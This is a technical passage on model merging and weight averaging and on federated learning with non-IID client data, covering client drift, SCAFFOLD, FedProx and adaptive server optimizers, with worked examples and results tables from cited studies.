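Later researchers generalized this. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) treats the weight average as an approximation to the ensemble that holds when the members' weights are close together. Its formula for the expected error has the same terms as one for ensembles: the members' bias, their variance divided by the number of members, and the covariance between their predictions. It also has a "locality" term, which depends on the squared distance between the members' weights and the average. The members should therefore make different mistakes, as in Page's theorem, while keeping their weights close together.

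Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a simpler bound for two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

Loss(average) − ½ · [Loss(θ₁) + Loss(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the bound limits the damage averaging can do but doesn't guarantee a gain. In Page's formula diversity lowers the error, whereas here a larger distance only loosens the limit. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of disagreement, because A and B compute the same function even though the squared distance between them is 16.

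### How much training the networks must share

Starting from the same random initialisation was enough for averaging to work in the 2017 test because the network was small and the task easy. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a randomly initialised network, trained both to the end on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error of weighted averages of their parameters. For a small MNIST network, the error rose by less than a percentage point. For all the larger image networks, some of the averages did no better than random guessing.

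Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while, then copied it and trained the copies separately. The copies could still be mixed with almost no loss if they had shared enough early training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 (a common small image network) needed only the first 3% of training in common, and a VGG-16 needed 1.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a ResNet-50 needed 20% and an Inception-v3 needed 16%.

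Unlike these copies, FedAvg clients train separately for only a few passes at a time and then start again from one model. The finding therefore counts mainly against training every client to the end from a random start and averaging once. It applies less when clients start from a pretrained model, and Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained start the most important single factor in merging language models.

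Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) show in *Model soups* how well averaging fine-tuned models can work. They started from CLIP, a model that had already learned from a large collection of captioned images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings. Averaging all 72 models gave 79.97% accuracy, below the best single model's 80.38%. They then built a "greedy soup" by adding models one at a time, starting with the best, and keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The average of the five models they kept scored 81.03%.

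An average of weights can therefore beat its best member, as the first test requires. But the method used here could leave out bad models, whereas the FedAvg server averages every model it receives. All 72 models had also trained on the same images, so the gain came from differences in training settings, while a federation's clients differ in their data.

### Merging networks that trained separately

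Reordering one network's units to match the other's can make averaging work. In the worked example, swapping B's two units turns it into A, and the average then outputs x. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) applies this to real networks, using three algorithms that look for the best-matching order. With them, large ResNets trained independently could be averaged without a rise in loss. Averaging narrow networks still raised the loss, so the order of the units can't be the only obstacle.

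Averaging gets harder with more than two networks. Crisostomi averaged five ResNets that had trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and got 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Aligning all five to a common order raised this to 40%, and rescaling the merged network's internal signals, which averaging had distorted, raised it to 69%. That is still well below the 91.7% that a single ResNet-20 reached in Frankle and colleagues' experiments. Crisostomi also applies the alignment to federated learning, to make up for the drift that long local training causes.

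Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, have more ways of rearranging their weights without changing their output. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) learn such rearrangements for both networks, guided by the merged network's loss. They measure the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the path between the two networks minus the networks' average loss. For a pair of Pythia language models with 160 million weights, the barrier was 6.28 with plain averaging, 6.04 after matching by weight similarity, and 0.18 with their method. At one billion weights, it fell from 4.60 to 0.23. It stayed low for a Pythia pair with 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine the barrier. A barrier near zero is a modest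 achievement by the standards of collective intelligence, because it means the merged network is little worse than its parents are on average, and it may still be worse than the better parent.

The other remedy is to make the networks wider. If the worked example has four hidden units, A can use the first two and B the last two, with all the unused weights set to zero. Averaging then halves every weight, so each network contributes ½ · ½ · x and the merged network outputs x/2, half the ensemble's output. A classifier picks its largest output, so halving them all doesn't change its choice. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that separately trained networks merge in roughly this way, with no reordering, if they are wide enough, which took 8,192 units per hidden layer in a simple network.

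Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, match the originals' average accuracy with much narrower networks by reordering units to minimize interference between the two networks. Two VGG-11 networks of ordinary width, trained separately on CIFAR-10, averaged 86.7% accuracy. Merging them by plain weight averaging gave 60.9%, reordering units for similarity first gave 80.4%, and reordering them for least interference gave 87.1%.

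They also merged networks trained on different data, which is closer to the situation in federated learning. One network had seen only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the other had seen the remaining five. Each had five outputs, so each output of the merged network stood for two classes. They added the weights instead of averaging them. With ResNets 16 times the usual width, the merged network scored 83.3% and the ensemble 79.5%. In their other two experiments with different data, the merged network scored slightly below the ensemble. Mostly, then, this kind of merging produces a single network that performs about as well as the ensemble and takes less compute to run.

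### Averaged weights against averaged predictions

When models start from the same pretrained model, the two ways of combining them perform similarly. Wortsman and colleagues tested their 72 models on ImageNet and on five image datasets that differ from it, such as one of sketches.

| | ImageNet | Average of five altered test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Weights of all 72 models, averaged | 79.97% | 51.45% |
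| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Ensemble with greedy selection | 81.90% | 49.44% |

Ensembles were better on ImageNet itself, and weight averages did at least as well on the unfamiliar pictures. Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for the gap between the two. Let α be the share of the second model in a mixture of two, and β a scale factor for the outputs. Then

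Loss(soup) − Loss(ensemble) ≈ ½ · α(1 − α) · [ −(curvature of the soup's loss as α changes) + β² · (variance of the difference between the two models' scores) ]

If the loss curves upward between the two models, the first term favours averaging their weights. The second term always favours the ensemble. It grows as the models disagree more and shrinks when the weight-averaged model is confident in its answers. The approximation fails for models that trained with a high learning rate and ended up far from where they started.

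One would expect an ensemble of the clients' models to outperform the averaged model when clients hold very different data, and several groups have tried ensembles in this setting. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (2020) shows that averaging clients' weights can blur the boundaries between classes that the separate models had learned. It proposes FedDF, which uses distillation, meaning that the server trains one model to imitate the combined predictions of the clients' models. The clients can use different network designs. The server needs extra data to run the models on, either unlabelled data or artificial examples from a generator.

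*Fed-ensemble* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2021) trains several shared models at once and sends each client only one per round, so clients do no extra work. Averaging these models' predictions worked better than several federated methods that train a single model, particularly when clients' data differed. *FedSDD* (2023) compared ways of building the ensemble on a highly non-IID version of CIFAR-10. Every kind of ensemble did significantly better than the single shared model. The best combined several shared models, each saved at several points in training, and did better than ensembles of the clients' own models. A server could therefore build it without looking at any individual client's model.

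## When each client holds only one or two classes of data

McMahan and colleagues (2017) split only one of their tasks by class, recognising handwritten digits, and the shared model still classified 99% of the test images correctly. Digits are easy to recognise, though, and *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) tried the same kind of split on two harder tasks as well. In the worst case, FedAvg got fewer than half as many answers right as a model trained on pooled data.

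### Accuracy lost on one-class and two-class splits

Zhao and colleagues used MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and one-second recordings of spoken keywords. Each dataset has ten classes. They divided each training set evenly among ten clients in three ways. In the IID version, every client got a random mix of all ten classes. In the two-class version, each client got two classes, and in the one-class version, each got only one. The server averaged all ten clients' models in every round.

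| Task | Pooled model | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, two classes each | FedAvg, one class each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.0% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 87.7% |
| Photographs | 84.1% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 32.8% |
| Keywords | 86.3% | 86.6% | 71.2% | 31.8% |

With IID data, FedAvg roughly matched the pooled model. On the harder tasks, accuracy fell by about 15 points with two classes per client and by more than 50 with one. These runs used batches of ten examples. With batches of 100, clients take a tenth as many steps per round, and accuracy on photographs with one class per client rose to 43.9%. Increasing the passes over the data per round from one to five left that figure almost unchanged, at 44.4%.

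Slow learning can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also started from a network already trained on the pooled photographs, and further training on one-class clients lowered its accuracy to 61.7%, about 20 points below the pooled model.

### Client drift with two clients and one weight

A model with a single weight w is enough to show how averaging can lead away from a good answer. Suppose two clients hold equally many examples and have the losses

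F₁(w) = ½w² and F₂(w) = 2(w − 1)²

Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's is lowest at w = 1. The shared loss is f(w) = ½(F₁ + F₂), and its slope is ½[w + 4(w − 1)] = ½(5w − 4), which is zero at w = 0.8. This minimum is closer to client 2's optimum because client 2's loss rises four times as steeply.

With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step takes client 1 from w to 0.9w. The same step leaves client 2 at 0.6 of its previous distance from 1. After s steps from the shared weight w, the clients therefore return

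client 1: 0.9ˢ · w

client 2: 1 − 0.6ˢ · (1 − w)

FedAvg settles when the average of these two equals the w that the server sent out:

w = ½ · [0.9ˢ · w + 1 − 0.6ˢ · (1 − w)]

Collecting the terms in w gives w · (2 − 0.9ˢ − 0.6ˢ) = 1 − 0.6ˢ, so

w = (1 − 0.6ˢ) / [(1 − 0.9ˢ) + (1 − 0.6ˢ)]

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Shared loss there | Distance to that point left after each round |
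|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.214 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.290 | 6% |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0% |

In a round of s local steps, client 1 moves a fraction 1 − 0.9ˢ of the way to its own optimum, and client 2 moves a fraction 1 − 0.6ˢ. After one step these fractions are 0.1 and 0.4, the same one-to-four ratio as the steepness of the losses, so the average balances the two clients correctly. After 20 steps they are 0.88 and almost 1. Both clients are then close to their own optima, so the average no longer reflects that client 2's loss is four times as steep.

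The clients keep training at the five-step resting point. In each round, client 1 moves from 0.69 to 0.41 and client 2 moves from 0.69 to 0.98, and the server's average returns both to 0.69.

More local steps also speed up early progress. Starting from w = 0, the five-step version is closer to 0.8 for the first six rounds, and the one-step version overtakes it in the seventh. An experiment that counts rounds to a modest target can therefore favour a setting that would do worse in a longer run. With the step size cut to 0.01, the five-step version settles at 0.79, but each round covers only about 12% of the remaining distance. Corrections such as SCAFFOLD are designed to remove the bias while keeping the extra local steps.

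Different optima alone do not cause the bias. If client 2's loss were ½(w − 1)², both clients would move the same fraction of the way to their own optima in each round, and FedAvg would converge to the true optimum, 0.5, with any number of local steps.

### Measuring the distance between a client and the population

Zhao and colleagues measured drift in real networks as weight divergence, the size of the difference between the FedAvg weights and the pooled weights, divided by the size of the pooled weights. Both runs began from the same random start. They linked this to how far a client's mix of classes lies from the mix in the whole population:

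dₖ = Σᵢ |pₖ(i) − p(i)|

Here pₖ(i) is the share of class i in client k's data and p(i) is its share in everyone's data. They call dₖ the earth mover's distance, though they compute it as a sum of absolute differences between these shares. If there are ten equally common classes, a client with only one has a distance of 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. A client with equal amounts of two classes has a distance of 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.6, and a client with the same mix as everyone's data has a distance of 0.

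They then proved a bound. Slightly simplified, with s local steps per round,

new divergence ≤ Σₖ (nₖ/n) · aₖˢ · (old divergence) + η · g · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · dₖ · (aₖ + aₖ² + … + aₖˢ⁻¹)

where η is the learning rate, g is the largest gradient along the pooled model's path, and aₖ is a number of at least 1 that grows with the learning rate. The first term carries over the old divergence and enlarges it. The second adds new divergence in proportion to dₖ. When s is 1, the bracket has no terms and no new divergence appears, as in the first row of the two-client table. The bound is only a ceiling, and it concerns weights, not accuracy.

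To measure the link, the researchers built clients at eight distances, with five class mixes for each, and trained for 500 rounds.

| Distance dₖ | Photographs | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.72 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| 1.08 | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.44 | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 44.0% | 44.8% |

As distance increased, weight divergence after the first round rose in every layer, while accuracy barely changed at first and then fell steeply. With ten equally common classes, a distance of 1.764 means that 98.2% of a client's examples come from one class. A client with 5,000 photographs then has about 90 from other classes, and accuracy is ten points higher with those 90 than with none.

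Different class mixes at the same distance gave almost the same accuracy, so the distance predicts accuracy well within a task. The relationship is weaker across tasks. The photograph networks diverged much more than the keyword networks but lost slightly less accuracy.

### A small shared dataset

A server could also give clients some of the data they lack. Zhao and colleagues divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs among ten clients, each holding one class, and reserved another 10,000. They used the reserve to build a shared dataset with equal numbers from every class, and each client trained on a copy alongside its own data. Sharing 4,000 photographs raised accuracy from about 44% to 74.1%, and larger sets raised it to 78.7%. The 4,000 photographs also halved the distance between a client's class distribution and the population's, from 1.8 to 0.9.

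In another version, each client received only a random half of the 4,000 shared photographs, plus a starting model that the server had trained on all of them. Accuracy came within about a point of the 73.1% reached with the whole set and the same starting model. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a gain of 30 points for 5% of the data, but that is 5% of the data held by all the clients together. Each client had 4,000 photographs of its own, so the 2,000 it received made up a third of its training data. The starting model already scored about 60% before any client had trained, so federated training added about 13 points.

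The remedy keeps the clients' private data where they are, because the shared examples come from elsewhere. But it requires the server to get labelled examples of every class from the right population, and federated learning exists largely for cases where it can't. Hu, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Convergence on Heterogeneous Federated Edge Learning*, add that such a dataset takes time and money to build. In their scheme, some devices send part of their data to trusted neighbours over short-range wireless links. This needs no public dataset, but raw data leave the client, which the traditional definition of federated learning rules out. They found that sharing 5% of a device's data sped up training considerably, and that going from 5% to 10% added less.

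### Batch normalization fails without any drift

Drift explains only part of the lost accuracy. In *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019), Hsieh and colleagues had clients with different classes communicate after every training step, which should prevent drift. Networks that used batch normalization still lost accuracy.

Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, rescales each internal signal using that signal's average and spread over the current batch. Suppose a signal is 0 for cats and 10 for dogs. In a mixed batch the average is 5, so subtracting it gives −5 for cats and +5 for dogs, and the network can tell them apart. A client with only cats subtracts 0 and a client with only dogs subtracts 10, so both get 0 and the next layer cannot use the signal to distinguish cats from dogs. When the finished model is applied to a mixture of cats and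 dogs, it also uses averages that fitted neither client.

Group normalization computes its averages within each example, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect them. Hsieh and colleagues found that switching to it recovered much of the lost accuracy. Part of the loss that looks like a limit of federated learning therefore comes from a poor choice of network.

### Do artificial splits exaggerate the problem?

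Hsieh and colleagues found that the degree of skew largely determines how hard the problem is, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' curve. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, found the same pattern with 30 clients: accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply as skew increased. They measured skew by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when clients have identical class mixes and 1 when they have no class in common. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg scored 66.1% at 0, 63.4% at 0.5, 58.9% at 0.75 and 43.2% at 0.9, compared with 70.5% for the pooled model. On the image tasks, uneven amounts of data and different pixel values had little effect.

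The loss in accuracy depends on how skewed real clients' data is, and most clients that have been measured are far from the level of skew at which accuracy drops steeply. Hsieh and colleagues grouped Flickr photographs of mammals by the continent where they were taken, a naturally occurring skew, and accuracy fell by 3.2% to 3.7%. Their artificial splits reduced it by 3% to 74%.

Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, measured how much the class mix differs between clients using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and about 0.69 for clients with no class in common. Handwriting grouped by writer scored 0.130, skin-lesion images from six clients 0.115, and pictures of objects from four sources 0.010. Chance accounts for part of the handwriting figure, because each writer supplied only about 230 characters spread over 62 classes. Artificial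 splits usually draw each class's shares across clients at random from a Dirichlet distribution, and smaller values of its parameter α make the shares more uneven. At the common setting of α = 0.1, such splits of two image datasets scored between 0.56 and 0.59.

Some real clients hold only one class of data. A phone that is learning to recognise speakers, for example, may have recordings only of its owner. For hospitals or keyboards, though, a one-class split is a stress test, and the 50-point loss it produces is a poor prediction of the loss to expect in practice.

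In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn that Dirichlet splits can also understate the difficulty of real deployments. According to their review, training on these splits often converges faster and more smoothly because they vary the class mix but omit other difficulties, such as a few clients holding most of the data or clients dropping out. They recommend using natural boundaries between clients wherever a dataset has them. This is compatible with the measurements above, because an artificial split can exaggerate label skew while omitting many other difficulties of a real federation.

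How the clients' data differ matters too. Siomos and colleagues grouped photographs by similar content, using a pretrained network and no labels. With ten clients, FedAvg lost 9.8 points under this split on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class photograph collection, compared with 3.1 under a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1. The content split also separated the classes more sharply, so some of the extra loss may still come from label skew. Siomos and colleagues caution that a harder benchmark isn't necessarily more realistic.

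### Wider and pretrained networks

The losses on Tiny ImageNet were small partly because Siomos and colleagues started from pretrained weights. Pretraining doesn't always help, though. Jimenez and colleagues had clients update only the last layers of pretrained networks, and at extreme skew these networks did worse than a small one trained from scratch.

Widening the network helps more reliably. Jian and Liu (2025), in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and α = 0.1. When the data went from IID to skewed, accuracy fell by 44.9% in the narrowest convolutional network but by only 2.4% in one 32 times as wide. For ResNets, the drop shrank from 44.6% to 14.8% at 16 times the width.

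The two-client example, in which both clients changed the same weight, suggests why. Suppose instead that there were two weights, and that client 1's loss depended only on the first and client 2's only on the second. Each client would leave the other's weight alone. Averaging would halve each client's progress in a round, but both weights would still reach their optima however many local steps the clients took. Jian and Liu prove that the divergence between clients' models shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width, and that at infinite width FedAvg ends with the same weights as pooled training. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks as the network widens and that local models move little in each round, so it doesn't show that clients can train locally without limit.

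Studies of large pretrained models report moderate gaps. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated-learning platform, fine-tuned language models on medical and financial questions. On Dirichlet splits, the federated models performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled data and better than models that a single institution trained alone.

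*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares federated with pooled training for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Federated π0.5 did no worse than its pooled version, while the other two models trailed theirs by 5.75% and 14.75%. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects in the simulated scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 43.25% of attempts after federated training and 22.5% after pooled training. They argue that a pooled model can memorise the training layouts because it never goes through averaging. The other two models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts on this test with either kind of training, so the evidence for a federated advantage comes mainly from one model.

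### Different data and different predictions

Clients with very different data don't necessarily make a good crowd, even though diverse predictions lower a crowd's error under Page's theorem. Suppose ten clients each hold a different class and train alone until their models always answer with that class. Shown a ship, one model gives "ship" a probability of 1 and the other nine give it 0. The ensemble's average is 0.1, so its squared error is 0.81. Under the theorem, this equals the average individual error of 0.9 minus a diversity of 0.09. The errors don't cancel because the nine wrong models all put the probability too low, and a vote among the ten models ends in a ten-way tie.

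The theorem doesn't cover averaged weights. In the two-client example, the differences between the clients' data hurt the averaged model when local training runs long. Client 2, the better of the two, has a shared loss of 0.25 at its own optimum, w = 1. FedAvg beats that with five local steps, reaching 0.214, but ends at 0.290 with 20 steps.

Clients with different data also cover more classes between them, a benefit that neither the theorem nor the loss against a pooled model measures. Zhao and colleagues report no local models, but on a test set with ten equal classes, a client training alone could score at most 10% with one class and 20% with two. On photographs, the federated models scored 33% to 44% in the one-class split and 67% to 69% in the two-class split, despite the damage from label skew. By the first of the four tests, they easily beat every member on the full range of classes,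 though not on a one-class client's own data. If all ten clients had held only ships, label skew would have caused no drift, but the model would not have learned to recognise any other class.

Coverage is weakest for classes with few examples. *SafeLM* (2026) tested federated language models that classified network traffic, using 50 clients. Overall accuracy fell only from 98.0% on IID data to 94.2% at α = 0.1. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.989 to 0.971 for harmless traffic, but from 0.927 to 0.854 for bot traffic, one of the rarer classes.

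## SCAFFOLD and other corrections for client drift

Taking many local steps reduces the rounds of communication needed but pulls the averaged model away from the shared optimum. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) proposed *SCAFFOLD* to remove this pull without taking fewer local steps. Each client estimates how far its own data push it off course and subtracts that estimate from every step. They also proved how much client drift slows FedAvg's convergence.

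### How much drift slows FedAvg

Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between clients by their class mixes. Karimireddy and colleagues use gradients instead. They assume that there are two constants, G and B, such that for any weights w

(1/K) Σₖ ‖∇Fₖ(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇f(w)‖²

Here K is the number of clients, ∇Fₖ(w) is the gradient of client k's loss, ∇f(w) is the gradient of the shared loss, and double bars denote length. At the shared optimum ∇f(w) is zero, so G limits how large the clients' opposing gradients can be there. B limits how much their gradients can grow elsewhere. Identical clients have G = 0 and B = 1. In the earlier two-client example, with losses ½w² and 2(w − 1)², the shared optimum is 0.8. The clients' gradients there are 0.8 and −0.8, so G must be at least 0.8.

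Under this assumption, and for bowl-shaped (strongly convex) losses, FedAvg gets within ε of the lowest shared loss in a number of rounds of the order of

σ²/(s · m · ε) + (1 − m/K) · G²/(m · ε) + G/√ε + B²

where m clients take part in each round, each takes s local steps, and σ² measures the noise from training on small batches. The formula leaves out logarithms and constants that describe the shape of the bowls. More local steps average out the batch noise, and the term with (1 − m/K) disappears when every client takes part. The term G/√ε is the price of drift. It contains neither s nor m, so neither extra local steps nor extra clients reduce it. With no noise and every client present, ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds that barely depends on ε. FedAvg needs about ten times as many rounds for a hundred times less error.

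A slow rate in a proof may only mean that nobody has found a better proof, so Karimireddy and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any positive G, there are strongly convex losses on which FedAvg's error after T rounds is at least on the order of G²/T². Each client takes at least two local steps per round. All clients compute full gradients and take part in every round, so noise and absent clients can't explain the slow convergence. The bound covers the worst case, and a particular network may train faster.

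The two-client example shows where the delay comes from. With several local steps of size 0.1, FedAvg settles short of 0.8. Smaller steps bring it closer, but it then makes less progress in each round.

### Control variates

SCAFFOLD gives every client k a stored vector cₖ, which estimates that client's gradient, and gives the server a vector c, the average of all the cₖ. Statisticians call such quantities control variates. All of them can start at zero. A round then goes as follows:

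1. The server sends the participating clients the shared weights w and the vector c.
2. Client k copies w into its local weights y and takes s steps of the form y ← y − η · (gₖ(y) − cₖ + c), where gₖ(y) is the gradient on a batch of its own data.
3. Client k updates cₖ.
4. Client k returns the change in its weights and the change in cₖ.
5. The server averages the weight changes and applies the result to w. It adds up the changes in the cₖ, divides by the number of all clients, and adds the result to c.

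Subtracting cₖ removes the client's usual pull towards its own optimum, and adding c replaces it with the average pull of all clients. If the clients could communicate after every step, they would all follow the average gradient. SCAFFOLD approximates this with gradients from an earlier round. If every cₖ stays at zero, the method is exactly FedAvg.

Karimireddy and colleagues give two ways to carry out step 3. In option I, the client computes its gradient at the shared weights w, which takes an extra pass over its data. In option II, it sets

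cₖ ← cₖ − c + (w − y)/(s · η)

which works out to the average of the gradients it has just computed during its local steps. Option II costs no extra gradient computation, and all their experiments use it. Option I can be more stable. Both roughly double the size of each message, because the client sends a second vector as long as the model.

In the two-client example, suppose the shared weight is 0.8 and the control variates have settled at the clients' slopes there, c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = −0.8. Their average, c, is 0. Client 1's corrected slope is 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 0, and client 2's is −0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 0, so neither client moves. Under option II the control variates also stay the same, because w − y is zero. Five steps of FedAvg would move client 1 from 0.8 to 0.47 and client 2 from 0.8 to 0.98, giving an average of 0.73.

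No other resting point exists. To see this in the simplest case, let each client measure cₖ at the w it has just received, and write f′(w) for the slope of the shared loss there. After s steps of size 0.1, the clients have moved by

client 1: −(1 − 0.9ˢ) · f′(w)

client 2: −¼ · (1 − 0.6ˢ) · f′(w)

Both clients now move downhill on the shared loss, and the average movement is zero only where f′(w) is zero, which is at 0.8.

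| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Distance left after each round | SCAFFOLD settles at | Distance left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.80 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 33% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 6% | 0.80 | 41%, on the other side |

With 20 local steps, SCAFFOLD overshoots 0.8 and moves back in the next round, so more local work is not always better. The full algorithm starts its control variates at zero and then uses their values from the previous round, which changes its path but not the point it converges to in these cases.

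For strongly convex losses, SCAFFOLD needs on the order of σ²/(s · m · ε) + 1 + K/m rounds, again omitting logarithms and shape constants. This bound does not contain G or B, so the guarantee holds however much the clients differ. For quadratic losses, Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that the useful number of local steps depends on how much the clients' curvatures differ, not on the distance between their optima.

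### Rounds saved on handwritten characters

Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, which they divided among 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round. They sorted the data by label in one version, gave each client 10% shuffled and 90% sorted data in another, and shuffled everything in a third. The table gives the number of rounds a linear classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. One pass over a client's data takes five steps.

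| Method | Local passes | Sorted | 10% shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient per round | 1 | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

On sorted data, extra local work made FedAvg slower than sending one gradient per round. It also slowed SCAFFOLD, which was still faster than both. On fully shuffled data, where there is little drift to correct, FedAvg and SCAFFOLD needed almost the same number of rounds once clients made five or more passes over their data. SCAFFOLD's messages are about twice as large, so its lead of 11 rounds to 18 in the middle column does not mean it sent less data.

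These results are for a linear classifier. With a two-layer neural network, SCAFFOLD reached 80.1% accuracy on sorted data after 1,000 rounds, and FedAvg reached 78.7%. With 10% of the data shuffled, SCAFFOLD reached 84.2% and FedAvg 82.8%. Karimireddy and colleagues called for much more extensive experiments on neural networks before drawing conclusions.

### Clients that take part only once

SCAFFOLD's weak point is step 3, because client k has to keep cₖ until it next takes part. A phone that takes part in only one round starts with cₖ at zero and never uses the value it saves afterwards.

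Karimireddy and colleagues describe SCAFFOLD as resilient to client sampling. On sorted data with five local passes, it reached 45% accuracy in 143 rounds with 20 clients per round, compared with 179 for FedAvg. With one client per round, it took 790 rounds and FedAvg took more than 1,000. But there were only 100 clients, so each took part about eight times over the 790 rounds. The convergence rate includes the term K/m, the total number of clients divided by the number sampled per round, which is how many rounds it takes to include every client once. With ten million phones and 1,000 per round, that is 10,000 rounds, as long as the longest typical training run on phones.

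Reddi and colleagues tried SCAFFOLD on federations with many more clients. One of their datasets holds posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They trained a next-word model on it for 1,500 rounds with 50 users each, so at most 75,000 users could take part. SCAFFOLD and FedAvg gave nearly identical results, since few users had a control variate from an earlier round to use. On the other tasks, SCAFFOLD did no better than FedAvg and often did worse. Reddi and colleagues suspect that control variates from many rounds ago had become stale.

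The server could store the histories instead, as methods such as FedVARP do. With a million phones and a model of five million weights, it would have to store five trillion numbers. It would also have to see each phone's individual update, which a cryptographic protocol can hide from the server under plain averaging.

### FedProx and adaptive server optimizers

FedProx limits how far clients move from the shared model but does not correct their direction. In this method, proposed by Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty, (μ/2) · ‖w − wᵗ‖², where wᵗ is the shared model it received and μ sets the penalty's strength. Clients store nothing extra between rounds and send no larger messages. In the two-client example, if both clients train to the end, the shared weight settles at 4(1 + μ)/(8 + 5μ).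 With μ = 0 this is 0.5, the same as FedAvg. With μ = 1 it is 0.62, and each round leaves 35% of the distance to that value. With μ = 10 it is 0.76, but each round leaves 81%. The penalty reduces the bias without removing it, and slows convergence. Li, Sahu and colleagues also accept unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg usually discards. Their main reported gain, 22 percentage points in accuracy, comes from tests in which 90% of the selected devices were slow. FedAvg then averaged the work of only about one device in ten, so much of the gain may have little to do with drift. They state that their theory shows no advantage over ordinary distributed training, and the best μ in their five experiments ranged from 0.001 to 1.

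Adaptive server optimizers adjust the server's step for each weight separately. Reddi and colleagues tested several, including Adam, which data centres already use. The server keeps a running average m of the clients' recent average changes and a running average v of their squares, and updates every weight by

w ← w + η · m/(√v + τ)

where τ is a small constant. A weight that seldom changes has a small v and so takes a larger step. This suits text, because most clients never type a rare word and send almost no change for the weights connected to it. With Adam on the server, next-word accuracy on Stack Overflow rose from FedAvg's 19.5% to 25.2%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, rose from 44.7% to 52.5%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 72.8% to 77.4%, and momentum alone, without the division by √v, gave the same 77.4%. On Shakespeare the methods were within half a point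 of one another. Clients need no memory and send nothing extra.

Client drift remains even when the server uses an adaptive optimizer. If clients take five steps of size 0.1 in the two-client example, their average change is zero at 0.69, so a server running Adam would also settle there. Reddi and colleagues found in their analysis that the clients' step size must shrink over time for training to converge, and that choosing step sizes carefully reduces the effect of client differences but does not eliminate it.

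### No method wins throughout

Researchers who propose a method choose the tasks and tune the settings, so comparisons by other groups carry more weight. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova on nine datasets. FedNova divides each client's change by the number of steps that client took, so that clients with more steps do not dominate the average. Ten clients took part in every round, which should favour SCAFFOLD because clients can keep their control variates.

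No method was best in every setting. When clients' inputs differed, SCAFFOLD came first or tied for first five times, FedAvg four, FedProx three and FedNova two, often by tiny margins. On one dataset of house-number photographs, all four scored 88.1%. When clients held different amounts of data, FedProx came first or tied for first five times, FedAvg three, and the other two never did. SCAFFOLD did badly on a forest-cover dataset with uneven amounts of data, averaging 63.2% with large swings between runs, while FedAvg scored 88.1%. Splits with one class per client were the hardest for every method.

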